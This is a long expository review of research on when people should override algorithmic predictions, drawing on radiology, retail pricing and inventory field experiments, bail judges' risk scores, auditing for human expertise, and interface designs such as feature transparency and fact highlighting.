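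Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the same data and finds a possible reason. Explanations were associated with better results than either the people or the AI achieved alone when people also learned the outcomes, and with worse results when they did not. Most of the experiments gave people little opportunity to learn. But feedback alone may not be enough, since it did not correct naive advice weighting in the demand-forecasting experiment.

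Experiments with generative AI show the same overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find 420 peer-reviewed papers and combine their results. Almost none of these papers were in the earlier analysis. People with generative AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The first figure is based on 1,955 results and the second on only 171, because most of the experiments didn't measure how well the AI did by itself. The agents may also have made mistakes, as Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

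So the disappointing result in radiology wasn't just due to an old image classifier. But neither analysis reports separate results for experiments in which people had private information. In many of these tasks, people and the AI worked from the same material, such as a photograph of a bird or the text of a review. A hospital therefore can't use the averages to decide whether its doctors should override an AI when they know something it doesn't take into account.

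We also can't infer how much private information people have by comparing their performance alone with an AI's. People may beat an AI at recognising birds because they are better at reading the photograph. But the X-ray AI beat most radiologists even though the radiologists had useful clinical history that it didn't use.

A direct test has to vary the private information and the AI's predictions separately, as Agarwal and colleagues did. They found no significant interaction between the two. Clinical history helped radiologists about as much with the AI as without it, and it did not make the AI's predictions more useful to them.

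## What do records of real overrides show?

An experimenter can decide who sees the clinical history and who sees the AI's prediction, but nobody controls what a merchant or a judge knows when she overrides an algorithm at work. It is also hard to find out what would have happened if she had followed the algorithm. Some firms have found out by randomly ignoring some of their employees' overrides.

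### Overrides in firms

An American retailer of replacement car parts tested its merchants' overrides of an algorithm for a year. The algorithm forecast demand from local car registrations, the weather and sales histories, and flagged slow-selling products for removal from each store's shelves. The merchants, who chose the stock, rejected these recommendations more than half the time and kept the products. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested whether the merchants were right. For more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed their overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others.

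The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall because most car parts are in the mature or declining stages, where the overrides did harm. But according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, they increased profitability by more than 23 per cent for growth-stage products, which were new to the market.

The way car parts are sold may explain this split. While a car is under warranty, dealers usually handle its replacement parts and buy them from the manufacturers. An independent retailer therefore has no sales history for a new part, but the manufacturer already knows how many units dealers are buying. Kesavan and Kushwaha learned in interviews that the retailer's merchants often talk to suppliers about this, and the algorithm had no access to those conversations.

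The profit figures alone could also mean that the algorithm, with no past sales to learn from, made poor use of new products' public features, so that a merchant with no private information could have beaten it. The interviews make private information a more plausible explanation, but they don't show how much of the 23 per cent came from it. Either way, because a product's stage is a public feature, the retailer can let merchants override the algorithm for new products only, though this rule doesn't determine which new products they should keep.

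Merchants' changes did better in a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, where they could adjust the demand forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025) reports that the adjustments raised profitability by 4.92 per cent on average compared with full automation. The web appendix by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele lists 24 merchants and 17,476 products, only 521 of them in the growth stage, so new products alone probably didn't produce the gain. It may have helped that merchants changed only the forecasts and left the rest of the calculation to the algorithm. But the two experiments may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

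Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, lets category managers override prices that an algorithm has set. Each manager follows one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and may spot a trend before the algorithm can track it. However, managers can only lower prices, and they choose one discount for all countries, while the algorithm sets a separate one for each. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, report two experiments that blocked some of these overrides. (Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.)

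They ranked the proposed overrides by the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. The first experiment, on 32,000 products in 12 countries, included only overrides with poor rankings. Blocking them raised profits, and the worst-ranked overrides did the most harm. The second covered Zalando's whole range, 650,000 products in eight countries. Blocking every override reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profits. Overrides with good rankings increased profits. Blocking those with poor rankings again seemed to help, but this time the effect was not statistically significant.

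So Zalando can partly separate good overrides from bad ones before it sees the results. As shown earlier, a designer can't do this from the public features alone, but Zalando's ranking also uses the manager's proposed price, which may reflect what she knows. The ranking is still an algorithm's prediction, though, so a correct override may rank poorly if the manager has noticed a trend that the algorithm misses.

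At Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, overrides seem to have had more to do with habit. A tool that recommended clearance prices raised revenue by almost 6 per cent in a 2008 pilot, but managers often ignored it after the wider launch in 2010. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, looked for the reasons in data from seven clearance campaigns. Before managers had the tool, they set prices by how soon the stock would run out, and merged price categories to have fewer decisions to make.

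Managers continued to use the old approach. In countries where Zara owned the stores, the probability of an override increased by 2.3 per cent with each additional week needed to sell the remaining stock and by 6.8 per cent with each additional price to set. It's hard to see why managers would have more private information about a garment when they had more prices to set. Franchise managers, if anything, followed the tool slightly more when they were busy.

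Zara later started showing managers the revenue measure that the tool was designed to maximise. This made no significant difference until the company added a reference point to help them interpret the measure. Franchises then followed the tool 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4 per cent. If a clearer display was enough to stop these overrides, they probably weren't based on something the managers knew about the clothes.

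### Judges and risk scores

Angelova and colleagues studied 62 bail judges who saw a risk score for each defendant and a recommendation to release or detain. In 37,855 cases, the judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release, 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain, and 18 per cent overall.

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, for example, they estimated what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. On average, it was an estimated 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent, more common under the judges than under the algorithm. About 10 per cent of the judges did better than the algorithm and the rest did worse. Nearly 70 per cent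 of the judges would have done better by overriding at random.

The better judges overrode about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar risk scores and recorded features. They also had similar politics and years of experience, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. A designer who looked only at which recommendations judges overrode would have had little chance of telling the two groups apart.

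Judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that included facts the algorithm didn't use, so Angelova and colleagues could examine much of the judges' private information directly. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict much more. They also became less likely to release unrelated defendants after hearing about a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. The drop was up to about 12 percentage points, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The better judges showed no such drop.

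Studies in other fields also find that people often override for poor reasons. Angelova and colleagues cite two of them. In one, managers who often overrode hiring guidance ended up with worse employees. In the other, most departures from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more.

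Courts use several risk tools, and these don't always do better than judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss an analysis of the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor tool mentioned earlier. In that analysis, the tool's recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions of judges working without it, partly because the recommendations were unnecessarily harsh. In a setting like that, an override could well improve the decision.

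Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their review that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges who received the tool's recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't receive them. A combined analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in both imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider it an open question when overrides improve decisions.

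### Why the records are hard to read

Court records contain outcomes only for the defendants whom judges release, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Firms have the same problem, since a part no longer on the shelf has no sales. The car-parts retailer solved it by going against its merchants' wishes in randomly chosen stores, but a court can hardly release a random selection of the people its judges want to detain.

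In Angelova and colleagues' data, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm depends heavily on how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which is unknown. The share is 98 per cent if none of them would have committed misconduct and zero if all of them would have.

Filling the gap by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded features also assumes that the judges had no useful private information. In an invented example, 100 defendants have the same recorded features. The judge releases 80 of them, and 8 of those miss their hearings. She detains the other 20 because of something the algorithm doesn't take into account, and 10 of them would have missed their hearings if released. An analyst who assumes that the 20 would have behaved like the 80 will estimate that releasing everyone leads to 10 missed hearings. The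 true number is 18, so his estimate makes the algorithm look better than it is and leaves out the benefit of what the judge knew.

Angelova and colleagues instead used the court's roughly random assignment of cases to judges, which meant that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose judges who release 80 per cent of these defendants see misconduct in 10 per cent of those they release, and judges who release 90 per cent see it in 14 per cent. Extending the line to a release rate of 100 per cent gives 18 per cent, the true figure in the example. This relies on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extended the trend in other ways.

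Judges may also have other goals. Comparing them with the algorithm at the same release rate accounts for the simplest case, a judge who ranks defendants by risk as the algorithm does but wants to release more or fewer of them. Bail suits this method because the law in that city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. In sentencing, a judge may also care about deterrence or fair punishment, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may have been a good way to pursue one of those goals.

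Even a judge who follows the algorithm may not agree with it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. One possible reason is that judges risk less blame for a release that turns out badly if the algorithm recommended it.

Finally, overrides are not a random sample of cases. Defendants whom judges released against a recommendation to detain were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those released as recommended. This doesn't show that the overrides were mistakes, because the algorithm had already rated the first group as riskier. Comparing them with other high-risk defendants isn't much fairer, because judges tended to be lenient with those who had fewer previous arrests and convictions. Similarly, managers at Zalando choose products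 whose prices they think they can improve, so their record doesn't show how well they would do on the rest.

### A test for information the algorithm lacks

A designer who can't experiment may still find out whether users know something useful, if the records include the users' own predictions. She could use those predictions to tell the hospital with scar tissue from the one with unforeseeable bleeding.

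The simplest test is to find patients whose public features are identical and check whether the surgeon can tell which of them will have long operations. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) asks this type of question, whether experts add anything that no algorithm could get from the available features. Exact matches are rare in data such as X-rays, so Alur and colleagues look for larger groups of cases that a chosen set of models can't tell apart. The test has four steps:

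1. Choose the models to compare the experts with. They can be a few existing algorithms or a whole family, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.
2. Sort past cases into groups within which none of these models predicts the outcome. With only a few models, this can be done by grouping cases that get the same predictions. With a large family, the designer can keep improving one predictor until no model in the family improves it much among cases with similar predictions.
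3. Within each group, check whether the experts' judgments go with the outcomes.
4. Shuffle the judgments at random among the cases in the group, many times over, to see how strong a relationship could arise by chance.

Suppose each hospital has 200 patients whom every model gives a 10 per cent chance of a long operation, and 20 of the operations at each hospital do run long. Each hospital's surgeon marks 30 of these patients in advance as likely to take longer. In the hospital with unforeseeable bleeding, 3 of the 30 marked operations run long, which is what random marking would produce on average. In the hospital with scar tissue, 16 do. Random marking would almost never produce a number that high, so this surgeon has information that the models don't provide.

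The usual way to measure the relationship is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. If Y is 1 for a long operation and Ŷ is 1 for a marked patient, then in the hospital with scar tissue

Cov(Y, Ŷ) = 16/200 − (20/200) × (30/200) = 0.065

Alur and colleagues call a group α-indistinguishable if the covariance between Y and the prediction of any model in the set is at most α in absolute value. Within such a group, they prove, a straight-line formula based on the expert's judgment has a mean squared error lower than that of any of the models by at least

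4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α

The formula improves on the best constant prediction by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² / Var(Ŷ). The factor of 4 comes from the fact that the variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4. None of the models can beat that constant prediction by more than 2α. In the example, α is zero and the guaranteed improvement is about 0.017. When the hospital predicts a 53 per cent chance of a long operation for marked patients and 2 per cent for the rest, the error falls from 0.090 to 0.057, an actual improvement of about 0.033.

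Alur and colleagues applied the test to eight leading algorithms and three radiologists checking 500 chest X-rays for atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But in a group of 148 patients, nearly 30 per cent of the total, every algorithm diagnosed atelectasis in every patient. One radiologist correctly ruled it out in 42.9 per cent of the patients in this group who didn't have it, while detecting it in 84.0 per cent of those who did.

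This doesn't mean the hospital should let her overrule the algorithms in this group. The published percentages fit 106 patients with atelectasis and 42 without. On those numbers, the algorithms diagnose 106 patients correctly and the radiologist 107, because she correctly clears 18 patients without atelectasis but misses 17 who have it. Her opinion is more useful for adjusting the probability that a patient has atelectasis. Without it, the probability is 72 per cent for each patient in the group. If she says yes, it is 79 per cent, and if she says no, it is 49 per cent.

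The radiologists and the algorithms saw only the X-rays, so the radiologists probably beat the algorithms in this group by reading the images better, not by using private information. The correct answers also came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so if radiologists share certain mistakes, those mistakes will look like useful information in the test.

In another of their examples, people did have information the algorithms lacked. They looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded, while the algorithms used only 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people in it. A predictor built from these features was right 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for the best set of human participants. But among photographs that the predictor rated alike, people's guesses helped to identify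 which groups had succeeded.

The test can also miss information that people have but don't use well. The pathologists in the Hodgkin's disease study would probably have failed it on their overall ratings of severity, although their nine separate scores did predict survival. The test also needs outcomes for all the cases, so a court would first have to deal with selective labels. Alur and colleagues restrict their work to tasks where the prediction doesn't affect the outcome, such as detecting a disease the patient already has.

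### How much is each side's information worth?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure how much better decisions could be if someone made perfect use of additional information. Let R(D) be the best average result that a perfect reasoner could achieve from a person's decisions D alone, and R(D, V) the best result from those decisions together with some other information V. The value that V adds is

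R(D, V) − R(D)

To estimate this, a designer trains one model to predict outcomes from D and another to predict them from D and V, then compares the decisions each would lead to. V can be an algorithm's predictions or a single fact, such as a patient's temperature. If V adds little, either it doesn't help predict the outcome or the person's decisions already reflect it. The same calculation, with the algorithm's predictions as D and the person's decisions as V, measures what the person could add to the algorithm.

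Guo and colleagues compared five AI models with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays. They used two blood tests as the outcome, so the correct answers didn't depend on other radiologists' opinions. For every model, the model and the reports together gave more information about the outcome than either did alone.

The measure can also show how much information people fail to use. When 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, their decisions without AI contained about 15 per cent of the total value of the available information, while an AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent. After people saw those predictions, their decisions contained only about 30 per cent.

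So a high value means only that the information could help. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices and then revise their estimates with the help of one of two AIs. The AIs were about equally accurate, but one used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. Perfect use of that AI's predictions would have reduced people's average error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the other AI. In practice, errors fell by only 0.3 points more with that AI than with the other. The difference grew to 1.6 points when the screen also highlighted the features that gave the AI information people lacked.

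### From a group of cases to the next one

A designer can use these results to decide where to ask for people's judgment. The car-parts retailer has reason to consult its merchants about new products, and the hospital in the scar-tissue example has reason to record its surgeon's marks.

Deciding whose judgment to rely on is harder. The judges studied by Angelova and colleagues had about 610 cases each, including roughly 110 overrides. That was too few to measure any one judge's skill reliably, so the researchers estimated what share of judges beat the algorithm and did not try to identify them. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would have the same difficulty.

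Even a reliable record of one person's overrides gives only an average, which may not fit the next case. The surgeon's marks were right for 16 of the 30 patients, so the hospital can predict a 53 per cent chance of a long operation for the next patient she marks. But she may have felt scar tissue in those 16 patients and had only a vague sense of unease about the other 14. If so, a mark based on scar tissue is much more reliable than 53 per cent, and one based on unease is very unreliable. The surgeon knows why she marked the next patient, but the hospital can't tell which kind of mark it is because it sees only the mark itself.

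## What can users be told that helps them override well?

The hospital can't separate the surgeon's good reasons for overriding the algorithm from her bad ones, but it can help her do so by telling her what the algorithm uses. The designer has a complete list of these inputs, though not of what surgeons know. A surgeon who reads that the prediction uses only the type of operation and the patient's age and weight can see that it doesn't account for scar tissue.

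Feature transparency gives users a short list of the algorithm's inputs. The designer doesn't have to explain how the algorithm combines them or guess which unusual circumstance will come up next, so the same list works for both common omissions and broken legs.

### One sentence about the inputs

The second experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tested this on 521 people, who forecast demand from a public feature A and a private feature B. Some of them learned from one added sentence that the algorithm used only Feature A. This reduced prediction error by 25 per cent. The average weight on the algorithm changed as follows:

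| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Private information minor | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Private information major | 0.28 | 0.18 |

These participants gave the algorithm more weight where B hardly mattered and less where B mattered a lot, and the gap between the two weights tripled, from 0.09 to 0.27. If they had simply lost faith in an algorithm that ignored half the data, they would have given it less weight everywhere.

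Telling participants the size of the algorithm's training set had no such effect. This makes sense, because the size is the same for every product. It may be a reason to trust the algorithm more or less in general, but it can't help anyone tell one product from another.

The new weights were still a long way from ideal. In the earlier worked example, where the participant's first estimates for the two products were each 26 units off, changing her weights from the left-hand column to the right-hand one cuts her average error by 13 per cent, from about 27.5 units to 23.9. The first estimates are invented, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the change in average weights may not account for the whole 25 per cent. Some participants may also have made better first estimates once they knew what B was for, or gone outside the interval between the two estimates when they had reason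 to.

### Departing only for private information

In their third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to stop participants from averaging altogether by steering them towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction. Error fell by 34 per cent. The two reductions come from separate experiments, so the nine-point difference between them only roughly measures what the steering added.

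It makes sense that this would work better than the list alone, because the list doesn't stop a participant from averaging her own misreading of A into her answer. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a theoretical argument about a similar question, in which the person's answer is an input to the algorithm rather than the final forecast.

The method works less well when the algorithm uses its own inputs badly. A store manager who has noticed that the forecast is always too low on warm Saturdays has no private information, because the forecast already uses the weather and the day of the week. If she follows the instruction, she will leave the error uncorrected. The radiologist was looking at the same X-rays as the eight algorithms when she correctly cleared some patients they had all diagnosed with a collapsed lung, so the instruction would have kept her from overriding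 them. In the demand experiments, nobody could interpret A better than the algorithm did, so the instruction could not prevent useful corrections of this kind.

### Why a similar statement did not rescue the radiologists

The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues also knew what information their AI used, yet they combined its predictions badly with their own judgment. This doesn't contradict the demand experiment, because the radiology experiment had no comparison group without that knowledge. But it shows that users can still make large errors after being told correctly what information an algorithm uses.

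Feature A is a single number, while the X-ray is a picture. A participant who knows that the algorithm uses only A can see A herself, so she knows that the prediction contains no fact she lacks. In Amin and colleagues' terms, the information overlap is complete. A radiologist who sees a shadow and an AI prediction of 30 per cent doesn't know whether the AI detected the shadow, missed it, or detected it along with something she overlooked. Each possibility calls for a different response, and knowing that the AI used only the X-ray doesn't tell her which is true.

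The value of the private information also differed. B could change the best forecast by 75 units, so participants who ignored it could make large errors. Clinical history made only a modest difference to the radiologists' accuracy. If private information does little to improve accuracy, knowing exactly which information is private can't help much either. Most of the radiologists' difficulty came from the evidence they shared with the AI.

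Shared evidence can cause trouble even when the list of inputs is short and clear. Suppose the hospital adds a field for earlier abdominal surgery to its booking form, and half the patients who have had such surgery have scar tissue. As before, operations take 165 minutes with scar tissue and 115 without, so the algorithm now predicts 140 minutes for these patients. Scar tissue still isn't on the list of inputs, so a surgeon who is used to adding 45 minutes for it will now say 185. That is 20 minutes too long, hardly better than the unadjusted prediction, which is 25 minutes too short. When a patient has had earlier surgery but has no scar tissue, the surgeon should now take 25 minutes off, although she has noticed nothing unusual.

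So a fact that isn't on the list can still be partly reflected in the prediction, because something on the list tends to go with it. The surgeon needs to know how much of the effect the prediction already includes, and she can't learn that from the list or from her own experience of scar tissue.

### Reminders of what the model cannot see

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tried listing what the model lacks instead of its inputs. They did this because, in earlier interviews, workers who screen calls to child-maltreatment hotlines were unsure whether their risk tool took account of what callers told them (it didn't) and wanted the software to make this clearer.

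In the experiment, 664 participants saw eight facts about each house and a model's predicted price, then predicted the price themselves. They did this for 12 houses with feedback and another 12 without. The model used only five of the eight facts, leaving out the number of full bathrooms, the rating of the materials and finish, and the type of heating. Adding these would have raised its accuracy from about 70 to 81 per cent. The missing facts pointed to a higher price for half the houses and a lower price for the other half, so participants could not do well just by always going above the model's prediction.

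One group received no prompt. A second group read a message once, at the start, naming the three facts the model lacked. A third group read the same message and then saw the three facts highlighted for every house, with a suggestion to take them into account.

The constant reminders changed how people worked. Without them, participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale tended to rely on their own judgment, and some dismissed the model because it was missing information. With reminders, the model's prediction and the three missing facts explained these participants' answers much better. One participant started from the model's price and then "increased or decreased the price based on those variables", which is close to what Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted people to do in their third experiment. Less experienced participants gave more weight to the rating of materials.

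But accuracy did not improve significantly. People in all three groups beat the model, by an average of about $17,500 per house without prompts, $15,600 with the single prompt and $20,200 with constant reminders. The difference between constant reminders and no prompts could easily be due to chance. Among less experienced participants, the single prompt made predictions significantly worse.

Holstein and colleagues suspect that the single prompt lowered these participants' trust in the model without helping them use it better. The participants had learned that the model had gaps, but by the time they reached a particular house, they may not have remembered what it was missing. The constant reminders seem to have limited participants' doubts to the three facts in question. This explanation would also fit the demand experiment, in which participants had only one missing feature to remember.

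A similar message helped a lot with demand but little with houses, most likely because people already knew how to use the missing facts about houses. People know that an extra bathroom makes a house more expensive, and during the 12 practice rounds even those without prompts learned to allow for bathrooms and materials. In their written comments, 80 per cent of all participants mentioned at least one of the three missing facts. With only eight facts on the screen, a reminder could add little. Holstein and colleagues expect larger benefits where users have hundreds of facts and get no immediate feedback, as on a child-maltreatment hotline, but this experiment didn't test those conditions.

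The type of heating could have led people to count the same information twice. It predicts prices well by itself, but adding it raised the model's accuracy by only 0.8 per cent, because the other facts already captured most of the information it provides. Participants were not misled, as only 4 per cent mentioned heating in their comments, and less experienced people who tried to use it during practice had stopped by the test. However, 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating, so there was little temptation to use it. The designer can't easily screen her prompts for this problem, because often nobody has recorded the facts the model lacks, and without records she can't check whether they add anything.

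Prompts raise another difficulty when the private information is hard to put into words. The participants saw the missing facts in a table, whereas a teacher or a doctor has only an impression. Holstein and colleagues point to research in which asking experts to write down their criteria led them to favour reasons that were easy to state but less reliable. A prompt such as "the model cannot see how the patient looks today" avoids this because the doctor doesn't have to explain anything. But it may also encourage her to rely on her reading of a patient's mood when the patient comes from a background she doesn't know well and she may misread it.

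### Should users know how arbitrary a score is?

Two models with nearly the same overall accuracy can give the same person quite different scores. A designer might tell users this, hoping they would rely less on the score and more on what they know. Whether the warning helps depends on how much the particular score sways users without it. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) measured this influence at a highly selective American university.

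The university's admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application in the 2022 cycle. Lee and colleagues built two models with the same method and the same inputs, one trained on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. For each of 19,545 applications, they chose at random which model's score to display. The officers didn't know which model a score came from and saw no sign that another model might score the applicant differently. The two models gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants, and most of the differences were in the middle of the range.

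When the models disagreed, displaying the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Larger gaps between the two scores had no consistent effect either. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions depended little on which score they saw.

That conclusion needs some care because so few applicants were admitted. Among applicants the models disagreed about, about 4.0 per cent were admitted when officers saw the lower score and 4.4 per cent when they saw the higher. Given the reported standard error, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between slightly below zero and about 1.1 percentage points. An effect of 1.1 points would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter.

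If the officers did pay little attention to the exact score, a warning about it would have had little to correct. They had recommendation letters and school counsellors' reports that the models didn't use, and the university meant the score only as a rough guide to which files to look at early. Other professionals respond more to scores. Lee and colleagues cite a study of felony sentencing in Virginia in which higher risk scores led to longer sentences, although judges still showed leniency to young defendants with high scores. Some users already tend to override mistaken scores without a warning. Lee and colleagues also cite records from a child-maltreatment hotline, where screeners were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

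The admissions experiment can't show whether the officers used their extra information well. Both models predicted the university's past decisions, and Lee and colleagues recorded which students got in but not how they did afterwards.

A display of how much the models disagree, like a confidence score, would be the same for any two applicants with identical recorded features, even if the officer had read a remarkable letter about one of them.

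### Showing facts instead of a prediction

All these methods tell users something about a prediction. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, consider an algorithm that makes no prediction. It searches a long record, picks out a few facts that matter in this case, and leaves the decision to the person.

They give two reasons for preferring facts. First, a person can connect a fact with what she knows privately, which is hard to do with a score. A hiring manager who has heard that an applicant fell out with his last employer will understand why his file shows a three-month job, and can avoid holding the same episode against him twice. Second, facts taken directly from the record are correct if the record is, whereas a summary written by a language model may contain mistakes.

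The facts shown to users should differ from case to case, as the broken leg example shows. Suppose a cinema's records do include whether each person is wearing a hip cast, which one in 1,000 is, and whether they live nearby, which half do. If the screen can show only one fact, and it must be the same one for everybody, the best choice under the simplest version of the model is the fact that varies most. A yes-or-no fact that is true of a share p of people has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for living nearby and about 0.001 for the cast, so the screen would never show the cast. If the algorithm can choose a different fact for each person, it should show the most surprising one, measured by the squared distance between the person's value (1 or 0) and p. For the man in the cast, this is 0.998 for the cast and 0.25 for where he lives, so the screen shows the cast.

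This version of the model assumes that the facts are unrelated to each other and that the designer aims to give the reader an accurate picture of the whole record. She might choose that aim because she doesn't know what the reader will do with the facts. Guo and Spiess show that if the reader's task depends on some unknown weighted sum of the facts, minimising the total squared error in the reader's picture protects against the worst case.

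The best choice of facts also depends on whether readers consider why they were shown those facts and not others. Suppose a screen has room for one of two facts about a patient. If true, the minor fact adds one day to the expected hospital stay, and the major fact adds nine. Each is true of half the patients, independently of the other. The designer shows the minor fact when exactly one of the two is true, and the major fact otherwise. A doctor who knows this rule can always work out both. For instance, if she reads that the minor fact is true, she knows that the major one is false.

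A doctor who doesn't consider how the screen's contents were selected does badly with the same rule. Half the time she sees only the minor fact and has to guess about the nine days. Her mean squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the screen always showed the major fact. This harm grows without limit as the major fact gets larger. The best rules for readers who do consider the selection are also very hard to compute in general, so Guo and Spiess advise designing for readers who don't.

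In a simulation with about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts. The algorithm picks each fact by how much closer it would bring the reader to the right answer for that home, and stops when another fact would mislead the reader more than help.

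No people took part in the simulation. The simulated readers wanted the same thing as the designer, knew how all the features of homes go together, and drew the correct conclusion from whatever facts they saw, except that they didn't consider why they were shown those facts. Real people are much worse at drawing conclusions from facts. In the studies reviewed by Dawes and colleagues, formulas combined recorded facts better than clinicians did, and an algorithm that shows only facts leaves that job to the person. It may be safer to keep the prediction and add the facts. In the house-price experiment by Guo and colleagues described earlier, people gained more from one AI's predictions when the screen also highlighted the features that gave the AI information they lacked.

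### Thousands of inputs, or free text

A surgeon can read a list of the algorithm's inputs before each operation if it has three entries, but not if it has 3,000. If she searched the longer list for scar tissue, she might find 40 entries related to earlier surgery. A longer list is also more likely to contain some combination of inputs that already stands in for what she knows, so a fact's absence from the list is weaker evidence that the algorithm hasn't accounted for it.

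Broader statements can replace part of the list. From "This forecast uses data up to midnight," a user can tell that the forecast misses everything that happened this morning, however many inputs it has. "The score uses county records and nothing from today's call" would answer the question that troubled the hotline screeners. Such statements work well when a whole source or period is missing, because the user needs to remember only one boundary, but they work badly when the gaps are scattered or the source is as detailed as an X-ray. If the designer knows which important things are missing, she can also name a few of them, as Holstein and colleagues did.

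Even a complete list of inputs is uninformative when it includes free text. If a model receives the surgeon's notes, and she has written "dense adhesions expected", scar tissue is among the inputs. It may still be private information, because a model can process a sentence and make little use of it, as in the experiment on rating creativity. The surgeon who sees "uses: clinical notes" on the screen may assume that the model has allowed for the scar tissue and stop thinking about it. If it hasn't, she would have been better off with a booking form that had no room for notes.

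For a model like this, it would be more useful to show how a particular fact changed a particular prediction. The software could run the case again without the sentence about adhesions and display both results, say 160 minutes with it and 158 without. The surgeon would then know that the model had added only two minutes for something she thinks will add far more. This still wouldn't tell her how many minutes to add, and if the notes mention the earlier operation elsewhere, the model may still have used the same information in the second prediction. Someone also has to choose which sentence to remove. The designer can't do that in advance for every patient, but the surgeon can, because she knows what worries her about this one.

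## Can a different division of labour make use of the information?

All the remedies so far leave the person to work out how to combine the algorithm's prediction with what she knows. People find this difficult, so it may be better for a designer to change who does it. There are three main ways to make that change.

| Arrangement | First input | Final decision | What the designer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
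| The person feeds the algorithm | Person | Algorithm | How the person's past estimates compared with the outcomes |
| The algorithm gives selective advice | Algorithm | Person | What people decide alone, and when they follow advice |
| Each case goes to one or the other | Algorithm | Person or algorithm | How well each does on which cases, and whether they have the same goals |

### The person feeds the algorithm

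Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 30 units and the store manager knows about a festival. The firm could ask her how many units she expects to sell in total, or only how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for what it doesn't take into account. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong call the first answer a direct forecast and the second a private information adjustment. In both cases, the algorithm uses her answer as an input and makes the final forecast.

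The manager's direct forecast includes her own reading of the weather and the day of the week, and that reading varies randomly from day to day. The algorithm already uses these features, so her reading only adds noise and makes it harder to detect what she knows about the festival.

In an invented example, the effect of her private information, v, averages zero and has a variance of 100. Her reading of the public features adds a random error with a variance of 100, and her judgment of the private information adds another with a variance of 25. If the firm subtracts the algorithm's forecast from her direct forecast, it gets v plus both errors, which have a combined variance of 125. The firm does best to multiply this difference by 100 / (100 + 125), or about 0.44, before adding it to the algorithm's forecast. The remaining mean squared error is 100 × 125 / 225, or about 56. If she gives only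 an adjustment for her private information, the error in her answer has a variance of 25, so the best multiplier is 0.8 and the remaining mean squared error is 20.

| Variance of her error about public features | Variance of her error about private information | Remaining error with a direct forecast | Remaining error with an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 56 | 20 |
| 25 | 25 | 33 | 20 |
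| 100 | 400 | 83 | 80 |

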